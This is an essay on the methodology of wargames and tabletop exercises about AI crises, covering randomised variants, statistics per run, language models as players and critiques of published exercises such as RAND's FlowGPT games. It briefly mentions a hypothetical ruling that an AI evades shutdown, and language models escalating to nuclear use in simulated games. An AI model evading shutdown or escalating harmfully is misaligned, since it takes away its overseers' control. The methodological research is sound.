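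An option can influence a decision even if nobody chooses it. Cantarelli and colleagues found that nursing staff's choices depended partly on whether they were shown a decoy, an option that makes another one look better by comparison. If the agency's staff list "do nothing", "isolate the affected data centres" and "shut down the national internet", the third may make the second look moderate. Collecting players' ideas before showing them the list may therefore help, though the experiment did not test that.

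The facilitator has to be ready for unusual ideas. If a player proposes paying data-centre owners to shut down and the facilitator replies that there is no rule for it, the other players will quickly return to the listed options. Written rules for the main actors that no one is playing reduce this problem. A few minutes of silence may also produce no new ideas, particularly if the players have similar backgrounds.

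### Making room in a two-hour exercise

No organiser can use everything in two hours. The cyber agency could fit in these practices:

| When | Practice | Session time |
|---|---|---|
| Three days before | Private ranges and best estimates, plus one paragraph on a possible future | None |
| Before the staff's options | Each player writes two options | 5 minutes |
| After the briefing's main estimate | Two reasons why it may be wrong, then a private estimate | 5 minutes |
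| Halfway through | Discussion of options outside the briefing | 10 minutes |
| Before the final decision | Premortem | 15 minutes |
| At the end | The first questions again, in private | 5 minutes |

This takes 40 minutes, a third of the session, so the agency would have to shorten the briefing or drop an inject. A second scenario or backcasting from two endings needs a longer session. If the exercise is mainly a drill, the agency can leave out the search for new options, because its staff need to practise the plan they already have. If the agency will use the results to decide what to buy, it would do better to keep that search and drop an inject.

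An organiser with time for only one practice should probably choose the private questions before and after play. They weaken an anchor less than considering the opposite does, but they show which judgements changed during the exercise. The organiser would also need a group that received a different briefing to find out whether the briefing caused those changes.

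## Running variants to test the effect of the framing

To test whether the framing produced a finding, organisers change one design choice, keep everything else the same, randomly assign participants to the two versions and compare the results. In *Game of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2019) asks whether American decision-makers would respond differently to the shooting down of a military aircraft if it were a drone, a question that suits this method well. Organisers can give two sets of groups the same crisis, with a pilot in one briefing and no pilot in the other.

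For the cyber agency, one briefing might describe "a rogue AI" and the other "a model running outside the company's control". If the organisers also shortened the second briefing, they could not tell which change had affected the decisions. If they let departments choose their own dates, the defence ministry might fill every session that uses the first briefing, and a difference between ministries would look like an effect of the wording. Assigning departments to sessions by lot prevents this. A facilitator who likes decisive action can also push every group towards a shutdown, so each facilitator should lead both versions from a script. Somebody who doesn't know which briefing a group received should classify its decisions.

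### Why the run is the unit of evidence

In a survey that randomises the wording of a question, each expert counts separately because each answers alone. Players in an exercise hear one another, so the group's decision counts once. If a former minister argues for a shutdown in the first ten minutes and nine people go along with it, the organisers have seen one argument succeed rather than ten people reach the same view independently.

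Private answers after play carry a little more information, but the players have still shared a discussion. Statisticians estimate how many independent answers such a set is worth with the formula

N = k × m / (1 + (m − 1) × r),

where k is the number of runs, m is the number of players in each, and r measures how alike the answers within a run are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than answers from different runs, and 1 if they are identical. With four runs of ten players and an r of 0.5, the 40 answers are worth about seven. Doubling the number of players in each run raises this only to about eight, while doubling the number of runs raises it to about 15. An organiser with 20 volunteers will therefore learn more from two groups of ten than from one group of 20.

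RAND's Viral Uplift scenario had 119 participants, but they provide only ten observations of what a group decides.

### What a handful of runs can show

In all four runs of RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario, the group wanted a way to shut down particular machines. If a share p of all similar groups would want this, the chance of getting four out of four is p⁴, which is about 2.6 per cent when p is 40 per cent. A 95 per cent interval excludes only rates that would produce this result less than 2.5 per cent of the time, so it runs from about 40 per cent to 100 per cent. The four runs are therefore compatible with most similar groups not wanting a way to shut down the machines.

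| Matching runs | Lowest true rate in the 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 4 out of 4 | 40% |
| 10 out of 10 | 69% |
| 20 out of 20 | 83% |
| 30 out of 30 | 88% |

More runs narrow the interval, but they cannot show whether a different briefing would have changed the result.

Suppose four groups receive the "rogue AI" briefing and all order a shutdown, while four groups receive the other briefing and none does. If the briefing had no effect, the four shutdowns could have fallen among the eight runs in 70 equally likely ways. Only two of those ways put all four under the same briefing, so the probability of a difference at least this large in either direction would be 2/70, or about 0.03. This probability is called a two-sided p-value, and researchers conventionally look for one below 0.05.

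| Runs of each version | Shutdowns with each briefing | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 and 0 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 4 and 0 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 4 and 1 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 3 and 1 | 0.49 |
| 8 | 7 and 2 | 0.04 |

The organisers need at least four runs of each version to reach conventional statistical significance, and with only four, a single exception rules it out. With eight of each, the result can be significant despite a few exceptions. With one of each, as in the two AI Futures Project variants, p is 1 whatever the outcomes.

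### An invented design with eight runs

Organisers often suspect several design choices at once, and they can test them together. In this invented example, a cyber agency has held exercises in which every group recommended a new legal power to shut down private data centres. The agency wants to know whether the design produced that recommendation, and it can afford eight more runs with eight players each. It varies three choices:

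- **Question.** The narrow version is "What should the government do about the rogue AI?" The wide version is "What should the government, the developer and the data-centre owners do, and when would it be better to wait?"
- **Roster.** In one version, all eight roles are government officials. In the other, three of the roles belong to the developer, a data-centre owner and an insurer.
- **Time horizon.** Play covers either one week or one year.

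The organisers recruit 64 people and assign them to runs by drawing lots within each profession, so that every run has a similar mix. When the roster has only roles for officials, the guests from companies play officials. The comparison then tests the effect of the roles rather than the effect of who attends. Before the first run, the organisers write down the outcome they will count, which is whether the group's final plan asks for the new power.

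| Run | Question | Roster | Horizon | New power? (invented result) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narrow | Officials | Week | Yes |
| 2 | Narrow | Officials | Year | Yes |
| 3 | Narrow | Mixed | Week | No |
| 4 | Narrow | Mixed | Year | No |
| 5 | Wide | Officials | Week | Yes |
| 6 | Wide | Officials | Year | Yes |
| 7 | Wide | Mixed | Week | No |
| 8 | Wide | Mixed | Year | No |

All four groups of officials asked for the power and none of the four mixed groups did, a difference with a p-value of 0.03. The comparison is fair because each type of group had two runs with each question and two with each horizon. The same eight runs can also be split four against four to compare the questions, and again to compare the horizons. Three separate experiments of that size would have taken 24 runs.

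The question and the horizon each split two against two, so there is no sign that either mattered. But with so few runs, either could still have had a fairly large effect, so the agency should not report that the wording made no difference.

Testing three choices instead of one also makes a coincidental match more likely. If four of the eight groups were going to ask for the power whatever the design, six of the 70 possible arrangements would line up perfectly with one of the three choices, a chance of almost 9 per cent. The agency can deal with this by naming the roster as its main comparison in advance. If it notices the pattern only afterwards, it should treat the pattern as a reason for more runs.

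Eight runs reveal very little about how the question and the roster interact. For example, the wide question might matter only when company roles are present to answer it. To test this, the agency would have to compare the questions separately within each roster, with two runs against two, and even a perfect split would give a p-value of 0.33.

If the agency can hold only four runs, each comparison will be between two runs and the other two. It could still vary all three choices by playing runs 1, 4, 6 and 7, which include each version of each choice twice. But if runs 1 and 7 produced the recommendation and runs 4 and 6 did not, the agency could not tell which of two explanations was right. The short horizon might be responsible, since runs 1 and 7 are the two that cover a week. Or officials might want the power when they are given the narrow question, and mixed groups might want it when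 they are given the wide one, whatever the horizon.

It would be better to use all four runs to test the effect of the roster, and to record the arguments in detail. If the data-centre owner offers a voluntary shutdown in both mixed-roster runs, and the players then drop their demand for a new power, the transcripts show how the roster could change the result. Two such transcripts are not proof, but they are more useful than only comparing the outcomes of two runs with those of the other two.

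### Experiments with human teams

*Next-generation wargames*, an article in *Science*, argued for games that many people play under controlled conditions, so that researchers can analyse the results statistically. The best example with human players is the International Crisis Wargame. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran it with 580 players in 115 teams and reported the results in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023). Each team of four to six people played the cabinet of an invented nuclear-armed country whose neighbour had seized some of its territory. In a second, harsher scenario, the neighbour invaded and prepared its nuclear weapons.

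Each team received one of four briefings at random. Some teams had a cyber weapon that could stop the neighbour from launching its nuclear weapons, and some learned that the neighbour had such a weapon against them. A third group was in both situations, and a fourth was in neither. Much of the earlier research predicted that vulnerable countries would be tempted to strike first, before they lost control of their own arsenal.

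The experiment contradicted this prediction. In the harsher scenario, 21 per cent of teams with only the cyber weapon used nuclear weapons, as did 11 per cent of teams with both the weapon and the vulnerability. No team without the cyber weapon did. Each briefing went to just under 30 teams, so roughly nine teams with the cyber weapon used nuclear weapons and none without it did, a difference that would be hard to attribute to chance. The difference between 21 and 11 per cent is only about three teams and could easily be chance. Organisers who ran a single game with vulnerable players could not have found any of this, because they would have had nothing to compare it with.

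The players also brought in assumptions from outside the briefing. In the harsher scenario, just over 30 per cent of the teams without the cyber weapon planned that kind of attack anyway. When players invent the feature meant to distinguish the two versions, the versions become more alike and the comparison may understate the effect. In an AI exercise, a group may assume a shutdown switch exists even if its briefing doesn't mention one, so the notetaker should record such assumptions.

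Schneider and her co-authors also wanted to vary the relative strength of the two countries, but they dropped the idea because each extra choice with two versions doubles the number of combinations, and they would have needed too many more teams. Instead, they asked players in a survey how their plans would have changed if the balance had been different. This needs fewer teams but relies on people predicting their own behaviour.

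Some variants show no effect. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a US think tank, describes 2023 crisis games in which experienced national security professionals received different information about how far a rival power had adopted AI, with no observable effect on strategy. A result like this can save designers from arguing over a detail, if there were enough groups to detect an effect.

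The choice of test method can also affect the result. *Evidence of the unthinkable* compares a survey experiment with an experimental wargame called SIGNAL. The presence of tailored nuclear weapons made escalation more likely in the survey, but the effect was smaller in the game. Organisers can therefore use a quick survey to look for promising variants, but they still need to check the effect in a game.

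### What standardising a game costs

Many wargame designers object that a standardised game loses the creativity that makes games worth playing. Schechter, Schneider and Shaffer (2021), in *Wargaming as a Methodology*, acknowledge that "guild-like communities" of wargamers have often resisted the methods of social science. The designers have a point. To make runs comparable, the International Crisis Wargame has no adjudication and no live opponent for a team to surprise or talk into a deal. Its second scenario is the same whatever a team did in the first. Players mark their actions on a list of 16, although they also describe their plan in their own words.

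*Wargames as Data* (Reddie, Booth and colleagues, 2023) describes a three-way conflict between analytical usefulness, realism and engaging play. Each option a designer adds makes the game more interesting but increases the number of runs needed to detect a pattern. With too few options, players stop caring and may choose carelessly, so the data are easier to count but less meaningful. Realism also causes problems. In SIGNAL, players treated the large country at the top of the map as Russia and the region to its west as Europe, although the map had no such labels. A designer who redraws a map between runs may therefore create a new variant by accident.

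The objection is decisive for innovation games, where a second identical run adds little. It is also serious for forecasting, because a game without an opponent lacks the interaction that seemed to make role-play more accurate in Green's experiments.

Organisers can avoid part of the conflict by standardising only the beginning. Groups with the same version receive the same briefing, script and time until their first decision. The organisers compare those first decisions statistically and treat the rest of the game, which develops freely, as exploration. A chief executive can still make an unexpected demand for immunity from prosecution in the second round. If the demand looks important, the organisers can test it in the next series by giving half of the groups the power to grant immunity.

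### Language models as cheap players

Eight runs with 64 busy people may take months to arrange. Language models can play hundreds of games in hours, which makes them attractive for trying variants. Snow Globe, an open-source system that Daniel Hogan and Andrea Brennan of IQT Labs released in 2024, runs open-ended wargames in text. Models, people or both can write the scenario, take the roles and analyse the result. One demonstration was a tabletop exercise on responding to an AI incident.

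Games between models have already shown how much a design change can affect the outcome. In the first version of League and Dawson's border dispute, the two states set their own aims and avoided war. They avoided it again when one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. But when the organisers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the models used nuclear weapons. The short instruction apparently had more effect than the additional weapons, although each version had only a few runs.

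In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) found a similarly large difference between games with and without a deadline. Three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Against the other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. Its median peak escalation per game rose from 175 (nuclear posturing) to 900 (above an explicit threat of a strategic strike), on a scale that ran up to 1,000 for full strategic nuclear war.

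Payne acknowledges that these results cannot fully isolate the effect of the deadlines, because the deadlines came with particular scenarios. Those scenarios included a struggle for a regime's survival and the fear of a first strike, either of which might make a player more aggressive without any time limit. GPT-5.2 also faced Claude, the strongest player in games without a deadline, in three of its four games without a deadline but only three of its eight games with one. Against Claude alone, GPT-5.2 lost all three games without a deadline and won all three with one (p = 0.10).

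Payne argues that the deadline is the most likely explanation because each model behaved consistently across scenarios. This is plausible, and would be easy to test by playing each scenario twice, once with the sentence that sets the deadline and once without it.

The rules also contributed to the most dramatic outcomes. GPT-5.2 reached full strategic nuclear war twice, but both times it had chosen a lower level of escalation, which a rule that simulates accidents then raised to the maximum. A report that counted only the final levels would have attributed the rule's effect to the model.

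A restrained result is just as easy to misread. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a game in which ChatGPT played Russia against 15 NATO defence attachés in an Arctic crisis. The model never made a direct nuclear threat, and specialists on Russia found it more measured than the Kremlin. Wolfe points out that the instructions penalised escalation. The model's training may also have contributed to its caution, and one game cannot separate the two effects.

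League and Dawson propose a test of where escalation comes from. It would keep the scenario and model version fixed and run every combination of two design choices: whether players write their own moves or pick from a menu, and whether they set their own goals or receive them. They estimate it would take a few hundred runs. With 100 runs of each variant, even a difference between 60 and 40 per cent would be hard to attribute to chance.

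### From model players to human ones

Repeating a game makes its result more precise but not more representative. League and Dawson compare this to weighing a steak with the butcher's thumb on the scale, where a hundred weighings give the same wrong answer. A thousand games with one model measure only one player, though they measure it very well. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, go further, arguing that such games provide data about language models, not about the human judgement that wargames exist to study.

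Models and human teams can behave very differently in nuclear games. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of Payne's games, which were played by models. In the International Crisis Wargame, only 9 per cent of human teams used nuclear weapons in the harsher scenario. The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because Payne's models had many turns and a live opponent, while the human teams made a single plan. But it would still be reckless to use the models' rate to predict the human one.

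*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) made a fairer comparison by giving people and models the same game. In a fictional crisis near Taiwan, 214 national security experts in 48 teams advised the US president. The organisers randomly varied the accuracy of a new AI weapon, the training of its crew, and whether China wanted to escalate or preserve the status quo. This produced eight versions, as in the cyber agency's design, but with an average of six human teams for each. Three OpenAI models then played 80 games each.

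The human teams responded to China's posture but showed no detectable response to the weapon's accuracy or the crew's training. GPT-4 and GPT-4o showed the same pattern, while GPT-3.5 also responded to the training. The models matched the people in eight of nine comparisons. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to try out variants with models, though in five of the eight matches neither the people nor the model showed a detectable response.

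The agreement was weaker for individual actions. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the human teams did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. The more capable models matched the teams less closely, so organisers cannot assume that a better model will be a better substitute for people.

When Lamparth and colleagues described whole teams of simulated players as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths, the results did not change significantly. The simulated players also rarely disagreed, even when told to discuss the problem until they agreed. Newer models may portray people better, but organisers would have to check this against human groups before relying on it.

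Models can still help designers decide what to test with people. The cyber agency could run each of its eight versions 50 times with a model from each of three companies, for 1,200 games in all. If every game ended with a request for the new legal power, the designers should look for a sentence in the briefing that makes that request unavoidable. If all three models changed their recommendation when the horizon changed, the horizon would be worth testing with people. People might still respond to the wording of the question even if none of the models did.

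The agency should trust models least on the choice of roster. A simulated data-centre owner who agrees to everything would make voluntary shutdowns look easy. The agency would learn more from an afternoon with a real owner who could lose customers.

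## Judging a published exercise report

Most readers of an exercise report cannot repeat the exercise with a different briefing, so they have to work out from the published text which findings came from the players. They can do this by tracing each finding to where it entered the exercise, and can then decide how strong a conclusion it can support.

### Tracing a finding to its source

A finding can come from a premise, an inject, a player's choice, an adjudicator's ruling or the analysts' write-up. Many sentences in reports combine several of these, so it helps to separate them first. An invented report might say, "Ministers lost two days because they had no way to test the model, and the attacks spread to hospitals." If the briefing ruled out testing, the ministers' inability to test the model is a premise. The two lost days may be the ministers' choice, since they could have acted without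 a test. The spread to hospitals was an inject if the organisers had planned it, and a ruling if the facilitator decided on it because the ministers had waited.

| Source | How to recognise it | What the finding can support |
|---|---|---|
| Premise | It is already in the briefing | Nothing beyond the outside evidence for the premise |
| Inject | It happened to the players, whatever they did | The same, though their reactions may be informative |
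| Player's choice | Players could have done something else, and ideally some did | A claim about how such people act in such a situation |
| Adjudicator's ruling | An action worked, failed or took a certain time | A claim about what the adjudicator expects |
| Write-up | The wording is broader than anything the players decided | An interpretation, which readers can check against the record |

The reader can then give the finding one of four grades. The lowest is an assumption, which is only as good as the evidence the organisers cite for it. The second is an idea or objection that came up once, which shows that people like the players can think of it. The third is a choice that several separate groups made when they had real alternatives, which shows a pattern among similar players. The fourth is an effect of a policy or design choice, which the organisers can show only by comparing groups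 that differed in little else. Even an assumption can easily be true.

Imagining the exercise with a premise reversed can show whether a finding depends on it.

### The FlowGPT exercises

RAND Europe's 2026 report covers three exercises with senior policymakers in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed them with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. In each session, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members. In the first turn, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model backed by the players' government, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a competitor released an open-weight model, which anyone could download and run. It was as capable as FlowGPT and had few safety constraints, so the ministers lost their leverage over FlowGPT's developer.

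RAND counts six issues that dominated the discussions but lists seven:

| Issue | Main source | What the players could add |
|---|---|---|
| When attacks become a national crisis | Players' debate | Their different ideas of a crisis |
| Acting against a national AI champion | Premise: the state had publicly funded the developer | How much political cost to accept |
| Managing risks that nobody can reliably measure | Premise: no trustworthy independent check existed | What to do without one |
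| Misuse of open-weight models | Inject in the second turn | How to respond without leverage |
| Protecting critical infrastructure | Premise of an attack, then players' proposals | Options from restricting access to the model to simulating attacks |
| Using the crisis to improve institutions | Players' observation | The idea that a crisis brings money and political will |
| Sharing intelligence with allies | Players' debate | Whether to tell only trusted partners or also potential adversaries |

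Three of these issues mostly restate the scenario, so any group that understood its briefing would have mentioned them. The designers made the state FlowGPT's backer, so acting against the developer was bound to embarrass the ministers. They ruled out any trustworthy check on the model, so the ministers had to rely on the developer's assessments. They then introduced a rival that was harder to monitor and safeguard.

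RAND's recommendation that governments build independent technical capacity to evaluate AI risks depends heavily on the second of these premises. If the briefing had included a reliable public laboratory, the players would have had little reason to ask for one. The recommendation may still be right, but the exercises could not test how well anyone can check advanced models. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, on which RAND based the exercises, is a better source on that question.

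The scenario also makes any hesitation by the ministers hard to interpret. They might have held back because they could not measure the danger, or because the state had put its money and reputation into the developer. A laboratory would help only in the first case. RAND could separate the two explanations by giving some groups a reliable test result at the start. If those groups still hesitated, they would need something other than a laboratory, such as a regulator that does not answer to the ministry funding the developer.

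The debate over what counts as a crisis is better evidence about the players. They spent time arguing about what they were facing instead of responding to it, although a cabinet can order defensive measures without agreeing on what to call the situation. RAND's recommendation to set thresholds for escalation in advance is plausible, but the exercises did not test it, and ministers with a written threshold might argue about whether the attacks had crossed it. The designers may also have contributed to the debate if they left the scale of the attacks vague, so the exact wording of the briefing matters.

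Some of RAND's other priorities contain claims that only people who did not take part could confirm. Participants found specific, practical information for the most exposed organisations more useful than broad warnings or silence, but they were playing the ministers who send such messages, not the hospital managers who receive them. International negotiations were too slow during the crisis, but every player belonged to the same cabinet, so the delay must have come from the scenario, the facilitator or the players' own expectations.

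RAND presents the exercises as identifying governance gaps, but a gap in the fictional scenario may not exist in Germany. For example, one finding is that national agencies lacked a baseline assessment of how exposed critical infrastructure was to AI-enabled attacks. If this was true only of the fictional country, it gives a real government no reason to spend money. An official could call the real agencies to check whether they have such an assessment.

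Perhaps the most useful idea was that governments could use public funding and procurement to get more information from developers. In the scenario, the state's investment made it awkward for ministers to confront the company, but it could also have come with a contract requiring the company to share its test results. A finance ministry can check whether its existing contracts do this, and the answer will not depend on how anyone played the exercise.

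### The Ottawa scenarios workshop

In March 2025, the Canadian think tank Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI) and the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, held a one-day workshop on AI and national security. About 30 security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives discussed possible futures. The choice of scenarios mattered a great deal, but adjudication hardly mattered because the participants did not play opposing sides.

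In *AI National Security Scenarios* (2026), Cass-Beggs and da Mota explain how they chose their scenarios. They combined five paths for AI progress up to 2030, two levels of human control and three possible numbers of leading developers, then selected five of the 30 resulting combinations. Only six of the 30 include superintelligence by 2030, but three of the selected five do. Cass-Beggs and da Mota favoured extreme scenarios because they considered them more challenging and more neglected.

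Cass-Beggs and da Mota report that the workshop's overarching finding was that governments must prepare for a full range of AI futures, including the possibility of AGI or superintelligence within five years. The choice of scenarios had settled much of this before the participants arrived, and the organisers had also sent them a background paper on the scenarios. Cass-Beggs and da Mota also argue that even a 5 per cent chance of such systems within five years would be too serious to ignore, and that acting now would cost relatively little. This argument supports the finding better and does not depend on the workshop. Readers can judge it by asking what each measure would cost and how much it would help.

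The origin of some recommendations is harder to trace. Cass-Beggs and da Mota say participants suggested that governments consider protocols for "scaled and predictable sabotage and retaliation". The same idea appears in their own list of responses to the scenarios, but not in their appendix on the workshop discussions. A participant may have raised it at the workshop, or the organisers may have supplied it.

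The appendix is more informative about the participants. They raised people's emotional attachments to AI systems as a danger in two of the scenario discussions and again in the closing session, although the scenario descriptions do not mention such attachments. This concern deserves more attention than its place in the report suggests, because the exercise design did not prompt it.

The closest thing to an experiment was a pair of discussions in which one country controlled the only superintelligence. When the United States controlled it, participants debated the benefits, though they feared that a rival might start a nuclear war to prevent American dominance. When China controlled it, participants identified no benefits, and some called it "the worst thing that could possibly happen". The assumed technology was the same, so the difference probably reflects participants' views of the two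 countries, although it could also depend on who joined each discussion. When somebody asked what would happen if American politics changed the alliance, some participants could suggest only that Canada should hope to stay on good terms with the United States. A Canadian planner could reasonably conclude that this case needs more work.

### Adjudicators and sponsors

An adjudicator's ruling can easily look like a fact about the world once it appears in a report. In *Adjudication*, Downes-Martin (2013) argues that the usual adjudication methods become unreliable when a game deals with a novel problem, such as a regional nuclear conflict, for which there is little experience or data. He gives two main causes: organisers wrongly assume that adjudicators are impartial controllers rather than dominant players, and organisers treat the players' decisions as the game's main output.

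The second mistake is harder for a reader to notice. Suppose a facilitator rules that an AI has evaded a shutdown, and the players then ask a rival power for help. A report that records only the request leaves out the facilitator's ruling that caused it.

The facilitators of Intelligence Rising are unusually open about their influence. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, they acknowledge that they helped design the game, ran it and co-wrote the paper, and were therefore "explicitly and implicitly pushing narratives in particular directions". They made many rulings on the spot and differed in how they decided whether a government could nationalise a company or how safe an advanced AI was. They also regularly exchanged lessons, so their three sets of recollections are not independent.

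The facilitators' notes may also have biased the findings. After a game, facilitators could fill in a form that asked them to rank the presence of 11 themes, including espionage, military threats and competition for research talent, all of which later appeared in the list of recurring storylines. Espionage may have been common, but facilitators who look for it after every game will also remember it more easily than a theme that isn't on the form.

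Organisers can make rulings easier to judge by writing down the reason for each important one and the most plausible alternative. They can also ask a second adjudicator to rule separately on the two or three moves that matter most. If the adjudicators disagree on a move, the report should present everything that followed it as one possible branch.

If a language model makes the rulings, as it can in Snow Globe, organisers can ask for the same ruling many times without showing it the earlier answers. If a shutdown succeeds in 26 of 50 attempts, the shutdown that succeeded in the actual game could almost as easily have failed.

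Sponsors can influence a result before an adjudicator has ruled on anything. In *Your Boss, Players, and Sponsor*, Downes-Martin (2014) describes how a game director's boss, players and sponsor try to change the game's design, sometimes during play. In one major wargame, a senior leader from the director's organisation and a representative of the sponsor overruled the director and changed the design halfway through. The organisers lost information that the sponsor needed and could no longer relate the results from before the change to those after it.

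Such interference need not be dishonest, but Downes-Martin cites three conditions that were present in nearly all cases of scientific fraud: the culprits thought they knew the answer, were under career pressure, and worked in a field where nobody expects to reproduce an experiment exactly. He warns that all three may apply to the people behind an important wargame. They probably apply at least as often to the people behind AI exercises, because many organisers already have strong views about where AI is heading.

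A sponsor has to explain what the exercise is for. Downes-Martin recommends an interview of about an hour in which the director asks the sponsor what they want, why they want it, why they don't have it yet and when they will leave their post. He once refused to continue until he had met the sponsor in person, and the sponsor then contradicted his own staff about the main objective. Readers can ask similar questions about a published exercise, starting with who wanted it and what decision they were facing.

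In both AI cases, a main recommendation fits an organiser's mission. CIGI created its Global AI Risks Initiative to advance international governance of AI, and the initiative's workshop led to a call for international cooperation. The UK AI Security Institute tests models, and the exercises it helped develop led to a call for independent testing. This does not prove bias, since people often join organisations whose aims they already have good reasons to share. But a finding that fits the organiser's mission deserves less weight than one that is unwelcome to the organiser.

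Payment is another reason to scrutinize a report, because it can create a conflict of interest. Clients paid for about 22 of the 43 Intelligence Rising games, and the groups that arranged games included AI companies and insurers. Downes-Martin thinks the conflict disappears only if the game's directors have no career stake in the outcome, the sponsor does not control their funding, and their superiors support them against interference. Few AI exercises are likely to meet all these conditions, so readers need to know at least whether the sponsor could change the report.

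### Whether game outcomes are evidence

In *Crisis games 27 years later* (1991), Levine, Schelling and Jones published an argument about games that they had begun in 1964. According to *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007), the argument started as a series of drafts in RAND's internal mail, and Robert Levine republished them because the issues still seemed relevant. Levine had taken part in RAND's own crisis games.

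Levine's strongest argument is that designers invent a game's history and the players differ from the leaders they represent, so errors in both can distort even the hypotheses the game suggests. Playing one scenario also makes it seem more real than the possibilities nobody played. Levine warned that many people will read a game result as a confirmed policy conclusion if its wording allows that reading.

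In the Canadian expert forum *What security benefits or risks should the Government of Canada consider* (2026), Balkan Devlen of the Montreal Institute for Global Security wrote that the Ottawa workshop had concluded that governments must prepare now for human-level or superhuman systems within five years. Cass-Beggs and da Mota had called their findings preliminary, and had chosen scenarios in which such systems arrive. A minister who read only Devlen's sentence would probably think the workshop had tested whether their arrival was likely.

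Thomas Schelling, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, replied that some events, such as misreading a warning or giving in to a bluff, require at least two separate groups that don't know each other's plans. An analyst working alone cannot produce a real misunderstanding, and neither can a team whose members share all their information. Schelling compared the problem to hiding a face in a drawing, where the person who drew it has to show it to somebody else to learn how hard the face is to find. He also observed that nobody can "draw up a list of things that would never occur to him" (*Games Without Frontiers*, Harvard Political Review).

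A single game can strongly support a modest claim about what is possible. If one careful team sends a message meant to reassure and another careful team takes it as a threat, the game has shown that people can misread that message. It would take more games to learn how often this happens.

But Schelling's defence does not apply to every AI exercise. The FlowGPT players all belonged to one cabinet, much like the players in RAND's US scenarios, so no opposing team could misunderstand them. The defence applies better to Intelligence Rising, whose teams can plan in secret.

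William Jones argued that games gave imperfect results, but better ones than other planning methods, such as preparing to fight the last war again. Planners have to imagine the future somehow, and Jones thought they could get plausible scenarios by starting from today's newspapers and adding tomorrow's equipment. Two decades later, *On Free-Form Gaming* (Jones, 1985) still set out the limitations of such games alongside their uses.

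The defenders' best historical evidence comes from games that American officials played about Vietnam in the 1960s. War on the Rocks reports that the findings were remarkably consistent, even though the players, situations and design changed. The lesson of a 1962 game was that if American troops went in, they would be there for some time. That game took place two years before the Gulf of Tonkin incident, after which the United States greatly expanded its role in the war.

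The consistency is less impressive if the players thought alike. In the Hoover Institution's *Games People Play*, Jacquelyn Schneider explains that the Cuban Missile Crisis strongly influenced how some decision-makers played the 1964 games, and that civilian advisers had also absorbed ideas from Schelling and others. The Vietnam games are also well known partly because they turned out to be right, so a fair test would include forgotten games that were wrong.

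Another reason to doubt games about AGI is that nobody has an established model of AGI to put into them. Designers of a naval wargame can look up a missile's range, but designers of an AGI game have to guess what the technology can do, and more play won't correct a wrong guess. *Crisis Games and RAND* also points out that Cold War crises suited games unusually well because two superpowers mattered far more than any other state and the time frames were often short. An AI race involves companies as well as states and may last for years.

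Cold War game designers had no reliable model of human behaviour either. In the 1950s, two RAND divisions built competing versions of a Cold War game, each with its own assumptions about the world. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) recounts that one division tried and failed to represent human behaviour accurately in the tables of game theory. The social scientists' version spread to universities and the State Department. Its popularity shows that people found such a game useful without a precise model, though not that its results were right.

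Defenders of AGI games can also argue for them without claiming that they predict anything. Players have to consider company rivalry, public opinion and technical safety together, while written analyses often take them one at a time. The game then gives people who disagree about AI a concrete case to argue over. Rubel (2006), in *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, goes further and calls war gaming a method of research, however people use it. If so, its results need the same scrutiny as other research, including comparison with real events where possible. Averch and Lavin (1964), in *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises*, compared decisions and the escalation of violence in RAND's games with those in real crises. Organisers of AI exercises could start by comparing their players' decisions with how governments have handled real cyberattacks.

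Levine's objection is strongest when an outcome depends on the AI, and Schelling's defence is strongest when it depends on people. A reader can therefore look for the first point in a run where the story depends on what a future AI can do. The players' bargains and misunderstandings before that point can be evidence about people, but the story after it increasingly reflects what the designers believe about AI.

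### What a report should disclose

Readers can trace findings only if organisers publish enough about the exercise. Schneider told the Hoover Institution that publishing an academic series of wargames had meant releasing the full design and data so that others could replicate it, which the US Department of Defense does not usually do. Policy researchers can also publish this kind of detail. *Superpower Crises in a Less Confrontational World* (Niblack and Kanter, 1990) describes a RAND game with a system for recording play and variables that the organisers could change before running it again.

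Confidentiality is a weaker reason for leaving details out of a report than it seems. The Ottawa workshop used the Chatham House Rule, which allows people to repeat what they heard but not to reveal who said it. Organisers can still publish the briefing, the rulings and each group's decisions without names. If they must withhold material for security reasons, they can say what kind it is and let an independent reader check it.

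Designers at CNA, a US research organisation that works with the Navy, argue in War on the Rocks that designers must be honest about the detail they include and exclude. CNA's *Wargame Pathologies* (2019) divides a wargame into ten elements in which failures can arise, from its objectives to its audience. This checklist adapts the idea to reports on AI exercises:

| Subject | What to publish |
|---|---|
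| Purpose | The guiding question word for word, and the decision that the results should inform |
| Sponsors | Who paid, who could change the design or the text, and what they stood to gain |
| Briefing | The full text, every option offered to players, and the evidence for each premise |
| Exclusions | The answers, actors and decisions that the design ruled out |
| Players | The roles and the players' backgrounds in separate columns, and how the organisers recruited them |
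| Injects | The text and timing of each, and whether the organisers planned or improvised it |
| Rulings | Each ruling that changed the course of play, who made it, the reason and the likeliest alternative |
| Language models | The model and version, its instructions and what it did |
| Changes | Anything that changed during play or between runs, who asked for it and its likely effect |
| Results | The number of runs and players, the main decisions in each run, and any unresolved disagreements |
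| Write-up | Who sorted the notes, which categories they used, and whose comments changed the draft |
| Findings | The source of each main finding, and whether it is an assumption, an idea, a pattern or an effect |
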